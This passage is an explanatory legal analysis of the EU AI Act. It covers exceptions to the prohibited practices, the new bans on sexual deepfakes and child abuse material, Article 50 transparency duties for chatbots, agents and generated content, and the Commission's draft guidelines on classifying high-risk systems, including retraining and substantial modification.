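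Other exceptions follow more closely from the Act. Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) points to paragraph 234, which leaves databases of faces for training AI models outside the scraping ban if nobody uses them to identify people. Developers may scrape those faces just as indiscriminately, but Article 5(1)(e) mentions only facial *recognition* databases. Similarly, the ban on crime prediction covers predictions about a person, not forecasts about a neighbourhood. Such a forecast may still affect residents by sending more police to the same streets every night. But if the police scored a resident solely by where they lived, that would be profiling a person, and the ban could apply.

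While lawmakers were negotiating the Act, civil society groups objected to its exclusion for national security. In the Commission's example, the exclusion even lets a private company run live face recognition for an intelligence agency without falling under the Act. But the system must serve military, defence or national security purposes *exclusively*, and ordinary policing does not count, even if it protects the public. If a police force uses the agency's system to look for burglars, the Act applies to that use.

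The main difficulty for companies is that many of the thresholds are vague. Manipulation must "materially" distort behaviour and cause "significant" harm, and social scoring must lead to "unjustified or disproportionate" treatment. An insurer may raise a speeding driver's premium in proportion to the risk, but the Commission does not say how large an increase would be disproportionate. In paragraph 7, it calls its examples "merely indicative" and requires an assessment of each case. That is defensible for harm, which depends heavily on the victim, and a fixed figure would encourage companies to stay just below it. But it leaves companies unsure whether they are complying when they could be fined 7% of their turnover. Most of the Commission's examples are clear-cut, and worked examples of borderline cases would help more than further definitions.

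### The bans on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material

Point (ba), the first of the two new bans, covers AI systems that generate or manipulate, without an identifiable person's consent, realistic images, video or audio of that person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activities. The best-known examples are "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. The person must have explicitly agreed to that particular generation, so permission to take or publish the original photograph is not enough. An edit does not count as manipulation if it neither exposes more of the body nor changes the nature of the sexual activity.

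Point (bb) covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, and has no consent clause. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), an article by INHOPE, the international network of hotlines that remove such material, explains that national law may allow a limited defence for some criminal investigations and for authorised testing of AI systems.

Jarovsky quotes the tests in Article 5(1a), which apply to both bans. A provider breaks the law in either of two situations. In one, producing the material is the system's intended purpose, and safeguards are then no excuse. The other concerns systems with a different purpose, such as ordinary image generators, and has two parts:

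- The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training or functions, and users can obtain it without significant technical modification.
- The provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent this outcome and correct misuse once someone observes or reports it.

A one-off result does not make an image generator illegal, because the outcome must be reproducible. But a filter that users can regularly defeat by rewording a request is probably not reliable. A provider that ignores complaints also breaches its duty to correct misuse, even if its filter worked well at launch.

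Deployers break the law only if they use a system for the purpose of producing the material. A designer who asks for a beach scene and unexpectedly receives a nude picture of a celebrity is not liable, although the provider may be. Many people who use nudification apps are private individuals, whom the Act normally exempts when they act for purely personal reasons. The European Commission said in 2025 that this exemption should not cover criminal activities. Whether the Act applies to a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate may therefore depend on whether national law makes this a crime.

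Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, notes that the 2025 guidelines do not cover the two new bans. On 2 December 2026, the European Commission announced draft guidelines in a press release, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The draft supplements the 2025 guidelines and explains how the bans apply. The Commission is taking comments until 8 January 2027, so the bans apply before the new guidelines are final.

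Providers need guidance most on safeguards, because the Act sets the standard without listing the measures that meet it. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. These measures would serve the Act's separate aims of preventing the material and correcting misuse, but neither example shows how often a safeguard may fail and still be "adequate".

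Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, argue for broader enforcement. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 of them, including 46 women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Eight women appeared in manipulated images that were still online. They also found 22 members on "gateway" sites, which place links to nudification tools beside a politician's portrait or biography. They want the ban to cover these sites and the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter.

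Gateway sites are a gap in the prohibition, because a website that only links to an AI system neither supplies nor uses one. Open-weight models are partly covered. Someone who adapts a model to produce fake nudes and offers the adapted model in the EU is the provider of a system with a banned purpose. The original developer is liable only if the model produces such images unaltered or with minor changes, and lacks adequate safeguards.

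### Enforcement so far

Authorities have been able to enforce the original bans since 2 August 2025, but by early 2026 they had announced no enforcement action. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a think tank analysis from the Future of Privacy Forum, describes supervision as "highly fragmented and decentralized".

National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement of the new bans. Victims and organisations can complain to the competent authority or go directly to court, and the AI Office has its own online complaint tool.

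On the day the bans began to apply, the European Commission took its first step under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. It asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent the spread of nudification apps. These requests for information are not findings that anyone broke the law. They could still have a quick effect, because people often find the apps mainly through app stores, and a store can remove an app without waiting for an authority to trace its developer. The requests will do less about the small, often offshore websites where Shultz and colleagues found most of the harm.

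## Transparency, high-risk systems and the guidance still to come

Article 50 allows chatbots, synthetic videos and many other common uses of AI, but requires companies to disclose them. It sets four duties, which the European Commission explains in the guidelines it approved on 20 July 2026.

| Article | Who has the duty | Duty | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Providers of chatbots, AI agents and other systems that interact directly with people | Design the system so that people know they are dealing with AI | Cases where this is obvious |
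| 50(2) | Providers of systems that generate or alter images, video, audio or text | Mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable | Standard editing and other insubstantial changes |
| 50(3) | Deployers of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation systems | Tell the people exposed that the system is running | None for ordinary companies |
| 50(4) | Deployers that produce deepfakes, or publish text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI generated or altered the content | Text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility; a lighter rule for evident art, satire and fiction |

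Each duty also has an exception for certain law enforcement uses. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. As with the bans, the lower of the two applies to small and medium-sized enterprises.

When the duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, companies had an English text of the guidelines, approved thirteen days earlier. The guidelines were not yet officially in effect, because the European Commission considers them applicable only once they are formally adopted. The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, offers the text in 23 of the EU's 24 official languages, all except Romanian. The Commission writes there that it "adopted" the guidelines, but it gives no date for formal adoption.

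### Chatbots and AI agents

Article 50(1) covers only systems that respond to people directly, so it does not cover spam filters. If a customer service employee uses AI to draft a reply, checks it and sends it, the customer is dealing with a person and needs no notice.

An AI agent that contacts a restaurant to book a table needs to identify itself. Its developer often cannot know in advance whom the agent will contact, so the European Commission wants agents to disclose that they are AI whenever they are reasonably likely to interact with a person. It also wants them to disclose whom they are acting for, which is sensible, but Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system.

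One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier situations, such as long conversations with AI companions, health advice or systems that children use. A sentence in the terms of use is not enough, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant".

A provider does not have to give notice that AI is being used if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The Commission limits this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies. A chatbot for the general public usually does not, because its users may include children, elderly people or people with disabilities, who may find the use of AI less obvious.

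This is stricter than the "reasonably well-informed" person in Article 50(1) suggests, although recital 132 does tell providers to consider vulnerable groups. The Commission's examples are also not fully consistent with it, since they accept as obvious the AI built into home appliances, which children and elderly people also use. Since a notice costs little, most providers will probably add one rather than argue about the exception.

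### Marks, labels and a company video

Providers of generative systems must mark the content their systems produce. The mark can be a watermark or metadata that people do not see, but providers must also make a detection tool available so that people can check the content. The technical solution must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable as far as technically feasible. Providers can show compliance by following a code of practice published on 10 June 2026. Those that do not sign it should expect more requests for information, and the Commission wants them to compare their own measures with the code.

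Standard editing includes correcting grammar, translating text and removing noise from a recording. Summarising a text or replacing a face goes further and requires a mark. The European Commission also excludes source code, and it exempts some industrial and business systems whose technical output stays within the provider's and deployer's organisations. Article 50(2) contains no exception for such systems. It lets providers take costs and feasibility into account, but this justifies a weaker mark better than it justifies having no mark.

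Deployers have to label deepfakes in a way that people can see or hear without special tools. Under the Act, a deepfake is an AI-generated or AI-altered image, video or sound recording that resembles existing people, things, places or events and that someone would wrongly take for genuine. The Commission takes "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist. A realistic video of an invented person can therefore be a deepfake, while a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not.

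This reading fits the purpose of the rule, since an invented eyewitness can mislead viewers as easily as an imitation of a real one. But it stretches the word "existing" a long way, and a court could reject it.

To see how the duties fit together, suppose a bicycle maker films its chief executive presenting a new bike, edits the video with an AI tool and publishes it as an advertisement.

| Edit | Must the tool's provider mark the video? | Must the bicycle maker label it? |
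|---|---|---|
| Correcting colours and removing noise | No | No |
| Replacing the office background with a mountain road | Probably | No, unless it misleads viewers about the bicycle |
| Making the bicycle look better built than it is | Yes | Yes |
| Cloning the chief executive's voice to add a sentence she never said | Yes | Yes |

The new background probably needs a mark because generating new content goes beyond standard editing. It needs no label because the Commission accepts AI-generated backgrounds behind real products if the advertisement does not mislead people about the product.

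The cloned sentence makes the video a deepfake even if the chief executive approved it and nobody meant to deceive anyone. The test is whether viewers would wrongly take it as authentic. The bicycle maker should put the label at the start, and repeat it later if viewers are likely to join partway through. If it had commissioned the advertisement and left all decisions about AI to an agency, the agency would be the deployer and would have to add the label. For a small company with a turnover of €20 million, the maximum fine would be €600,000.

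Works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional still need a disclosure, but it may be discreet enough not to spoil the work. Private individuals who post deepfakes for purely personal reasons do not have to label them, although the provider of the tool must still mark the content.

Text needs a label only if a deployer publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. An AI-generated summary of a news article about a town council's decision is one example. A newspaper can omit the label if a person reviews the summary and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The review must deal with the substance and include fact-checking, so a spell-check is not enough. If an AI system makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text, the newspaper loses the exception.

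### AI in regulated products

The duties for high-risk systems are much heavier than those in Article 50. Article 6(5), rather than Article 96, requires guidelines on which systems are high-risk. An article by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, gives the deadline as 2 February 2026 and reports that a senior Commission official signalled a delay a week before that date. The Commission published a draft on 19 May.

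The Digital Omnibus gave companies more time to use the guidance. The law firm William Fry's note *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* reports a postponement of sixteen months for Annex III uses and twelve months for Annex I products.

A system can become high-risk through either annex. Under Annex I, it must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and product law must require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks the product.

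In the draft, the European Commission explains that an AI system is a safety component if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger, as with a camera system that stops a robot when someone comes too close. It is also a safety component if its failure may endanger people or property, whatever its purpose. For example, software that makes a gas boiler more efficient is a safety component if a malfunction could cause a carbon monoxide leak, but software that only schedules the heating is not if the worst result is a cold house or a higher bill.

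The draft relies on the definition of "safety component" in Article 3(14) as it stood in May. The Digital Omnibus has since amended that definition, so the Commission will have to check its examples against the new wording.

The condition on third-party assessment is more contentious. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. The Commission considers the AI system high-risk even then, because the manufacturer's choice of procedure should not determine the level of risk. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), a law firm's analysis from the consultation period, calls this a broad interpretation that covers more products than businesses may have assumed.

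A manufacturer could object that an outside assessment is not "required" if the law offers an alternative. The best answer is recital 15 of the 2025 Toy Safety Regulation, in which lawmakers adopted the Commission's reading for toys. A recital in another law is not conclusive, but it is good evidence of what the same lawmakers meant, and the Commission probably has the better argument.

The AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to products in Section B of Annex I, such as cars. Lawmakers have to bring those requirements in through sectoral law.

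### Hiring, lending and other listed uses

Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. Whether a system falls under one of these uses depends on the provider's intended purpose. A promise that a person will make the final decision does not exempt the system, because human oversight is itself a requirement for high-risk systems.

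The European Commission determines the intended purpose from all of the provider's materials, including its instructions, contracts and advertising, so a provider cannot exclude hiring in its terms of use and then advertise the system to recruiters. The Commission also considers a general-purpose system high-risk if the provider presents it as suitable for a wide range of tasks and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, especially if such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

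This could make many ordinary chatbots high-risk. It also seems to go beyond Article 3(12), which defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, whereas the Commission also considers what the provider fails to rule out. The Commission's reading prevents providers from profiting from high-risk uses while avoiding the duties attached to them. But the final guidelines should explain how clearly a provider must exclude a use and what it must do if customers ignore the exclusion.

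The European Commission treats linked AI agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. An employer might use one agent to extract information from CVs, another to summarise it and a third to rank the applicants. The extraction agent might be exempt on its own, but not as part of this chain. Without this rule, a provider could avoid the high-risk duties by dividing a hiring system into parts.

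The wording still needs work because paragraph 75 applies the rule only where the linked agents serve a high-risk purpose, while paragraph 90 could be read to deny the exemption to any part of an interconnected agent system. The narrower version in paragraph 75 makes more sense, since an agent that only books interview rooms has no influence on who gets the job.

Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that performs at least one of four kinds of task:

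- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for;
- improving the result of completed human work, for example by flagging contradictions in a finished report;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- preparing for an assessment, for example by finding the laws relevant to a benefits claim.

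The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their performance, behaviour or health. A system that ranks job applicants by their likely performance is profiling them. Software that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions is also profiling if it evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

Providers assess for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption, but the Commission wants them to interpret the conditions narrowly. In its view, labelling documents as "useful" or "less useful" goes beyond a narrow procedural task. The strict reading is reasonable in this example, because an official may never open a document marked "less useful". Osborne Clarke expects the exemption to be narrower than many providers anticipate.

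The Commission originally planned to close the consultation on 23 June 2026, but its service desk page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, gives the date as 23 July. No final text appears to have followed by early December. According to Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published*, there is no formal timetable, but the plan is to agree the text before the high-risk rules apply.

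### The missing guidance

The classification guidelines will tell companies whether a system is high-risk, but not how to comply. The Commission has announced or begun work on much of the remaining guidance:

| Subject | Last known state |
|---|---|
| High-risk requirements and the duties of providers and deployers | Announced in the May 2026 draft |
| Duties along the supply chain (Article 25) | In preparation in May 2026 |
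| Substantial modification | The supply chain guidelines are to cover when someone who modifies a system becomes its provider |
| Combining AI Act compliance with procedures under Annex I law | Due by 1 August 2027 |
| Overlap with data protection law | Joint guidelines with the European Data Protection Board in preparation in July 2026 |

The guidance on the requirements matters most because the Act states many of them in general terms. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A company that sells a hiring system needs to know what level is appropriate, how to measure it and whether the system must be equally accurate for different groups. Harmonised standards should cover some of this, but the European Parliament noted that almost all are still missing.

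Guidance on the supply chain would help companies that combine products from several suppliers. If an employer links three agents from different vendors into a hiring system, someone has to take on the provider's duties for the combined system. Under Article 25, the employer may become the provider if it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. But the vendors know far more about how the individual agents work, so the employer will need information from them to comply.

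### When retraining makes a new provider

An employer can also become a provider by making a substantial modification to a high-risk system. Suppose an employer buys a system that ranks job applicants and retrains it on its own hiring records, a change the vendor's conformity assessment did not foresee. Overall accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, but accuracy for applicants over 50 falls from 79% to 72%.

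The purpose has not changed, so the retraining is a substantial modification only if it has affected the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements. The higher average suggests an improvement, but the result for older applicants suggests a new problem with the data or accuracy. If the retraining is a substantial modification, the employer takes on the provider's duties, including a new conformity assessment. Otherwise the employer remains a deployer.

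The guidelines need to explain whether a better average can make up for a loss in one group, and how large a loss has to be to count. They also need to deal with the practical difficulty that the employer cannot know whether it has become a provider until it has done some of the testing the Act expects of providers.

Planned changes are easier because, under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in its initial assessment. A provider could therefore set limits for retraining, such as a minimum accuracy for each age group. The Commission could make this rule much more useful by showing how detailed such a plan has to be.

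The test also matters for older systems. The European Commission explains that the high-risk rules generally apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Recital 177 equates a significant change with a substantial modification. A private employer that bought its hiring system before the rules apply may therefore be able to use it indefinitely without complying, as long as no retraining or other update substantially modifies it.

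For general-purpose AI models, the Commission has already chosen a number. Under its 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than one third of the computing power that went into training the original. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each parameter and each token, or piece of text. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives:

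$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24}$$

The one-third threshold is 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. A company that retrains the whole model on 10 billion tokens uses about 4.2 × 10²¹, or one five-hundredth of that. It would need to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to become a provider.

Companies can check this threshold before they start, which is a big advantage. But it would work badly for the hiring system, because a little retraining can make a system unfair to older applicants, while extensive retraining may change little that matters. For high-risk systems, limits on changes in performance would fit the legal definition better, though they require more testing.

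### Product law and data protection

A manufacturer of medical AI has to comply with both the AI Act and the medical device rules, which have their own procedures for approving changes. If it retrains software that detects tumours, it may have to assess the same update under both. The Act allows manufacturers to combine the risk and quality management required under both sets of rules, but the European Commission does little more than repeat this permission in its draft classification guidelines. Manufacturers need an example that shows which tests and documents can serve both laws, and what to do if only one law requires a new assessment.

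The Commission says that "safety component" has its own meaning in the AI Act, independent of the product laws. This makes the Act more uniform across sectors, but a manufacturer may have to classify the same part twice, once under the Act and once under product law.

The overlap with data protection law affects many more companies. Article 50(3) requires a shop that uses emotion recognition on its customers to tell them that the system is running, but the AI Act does not require the shop to explain why. Data protection law requires both that explanation and a legal basis for processing the data. The European Commission allows the shop to combine the two notices.

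To find out whether retraining has made the hiring system less accurate for disabled applicants, the employer may need data about their health, which data protection law protects especially strictly. The joint guidelines would be most useful if they explained when the employer may use such data for this test and how long it may keep them.
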